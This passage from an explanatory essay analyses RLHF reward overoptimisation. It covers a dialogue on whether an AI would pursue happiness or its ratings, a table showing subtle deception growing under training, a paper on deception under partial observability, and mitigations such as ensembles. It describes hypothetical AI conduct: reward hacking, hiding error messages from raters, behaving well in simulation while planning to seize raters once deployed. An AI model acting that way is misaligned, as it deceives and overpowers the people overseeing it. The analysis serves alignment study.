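Tyre proposes giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, along with similar ones that he wouldn't, such as going camping and hating it. His concept of happiness is vague, so the AI's version only needs to fall within an acceptable region, and enough examples might mark out that region along every dimension that matters. For example, he wouldn't mind if the AI came to favour people running on computers over biological ones, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with beings that acted happy and felt nothing.

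A large number of examples can't guarantee this, because the examples also have to vary in the right ways. In a trillion scenes of real picnics and camping trips, everyone who acts happy is also conscious. The labels fit "people feel happy" and "people act as if they feel happy" equally well, and another trillion such scenes would not distinguish them. Someone would have to think of the distinction, include cases where only one is true, and label them correctly. Tyre's argument therefore works for the dimensions people think to vary and can judge, but a strong search could exploit any of the others.

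Wentworth thinks an AI would probably learn a human-like concept of happiness even without labels, and that optimising for that concept might turn out all right. But he doubts that training would make it the AI's goal. Training favours ratings over happiness wherever the two differ, so he expects the system to end up aiming at the rating process. Once deployed, it might, for example, lock the raters into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button.

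Tyre objects that developers would penalise such behaviour in simulations. Wentworth answers that a system with a detailed model of its training would know that the real raters were outside the simulation and would give it low ratings. It would therefore behave well in the simulation, but by the same reasoning it would seize the raters once it could reach them.

The first part of Wentworth's argument has some support. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball had learned what earned approval instead of what people wanted. But it may have learned just a position relative to the camera, without any concept of a person judging it. The suits scenario needs a system that represents the rating process and plans towards it. Tyre guessed that GPT-4 was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. He also sees an encouraging precedent in human evolution, which he expanded into a post,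 *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Natural selection gave people a desire for status, and they still pursue it in careers that didn't exist when the desire evolved. In the dialogue he admits that he may be choosing status as evolution's target only because people ended up pursuing it.

The overoptimisation experiments don't settle this disagreement, because they measure the quality of a system's answers, not what the system is aiming at. Better raters might not settle it either. If raters knew everything, every label would be correct and ratings would agree with happiness throughout training, but Wentworth says the training would not determine which of the two the system pursued afterwards.

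### When people rate a system's own outputs

Tyre raises a separate problem with RLHF, which Wentworth agrees is also lethal. Raters judge outputs that the system itself produces, and training discourages the misleading answers they catch but reinforces the ones they miss.

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are honest, 9% are clumsily misleading and 1% are subtly misleading. Each round of training leaves the weight of the honest answers unchanged. It halves the weight of the clumsy ones, because raters usually catch them, and increases the weight of the subtle ones by half, because they sound better than honest answers.

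| Round | Honest | Clumsily misleading | Subtly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 89% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.006% | 39% |

The chatbot becomes more honest for the first three rounds, then less honest, while the deception that raters notice keeps declining.

Tyre points out that even if people instead rated a fixed set of situations, which the system's outputs could not influence, the system would learn to exploit the resulting reward model in much the same way.

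*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF can fail in two ways when raters see only part of what happens, and one of them is deception. For example, if raters judge a software assistant by its log, hiding an error message may earn as much approval as fixing the error. In a discussion of the paper, a co-author agreed that the problem would remain even if the developer knew exactly how raters value everything they can see. Noise-free labels would therefore not solve it.

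### Fresh labels, limited search and uncertainty

One response is to collect new labels as the system changes. If training leads to strange answers that the reward model overrates, people can compare them with ordinary answers, and the developer can retrain the reward model on those comparisons. This corrects errors that raters would notice, but it doesn't help with the subtle answers in the table, because raters would favour them again in each new round.

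A developer can also limit the search. In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty worked much like stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The 2026 law suggests letting the permitted drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of drift. It doesn't give the starting point, because nobody has measured p, an idealised quantity, for a real chatbot. Finding the peak in practice requires a check more trustworthy than the reward model.

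The third reply is to allow for uncertainty in the reward. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on familiar kinds of answer and 3 on unfamiliar ones. With true values spread as before, a familiar answer scoring 4 has a true value of 2 on average, but an unfamiliar one scoring 6 has a true value of only 0.6. A system that properly allowed for these errors would choose the familiar answer despite its lower score.

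Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which such ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one of these papers, Eisenstein and co-authors conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Disagreement between the models also can't reveal an error they all learned from the same labels, such as scoring answers higher for a confident tone.
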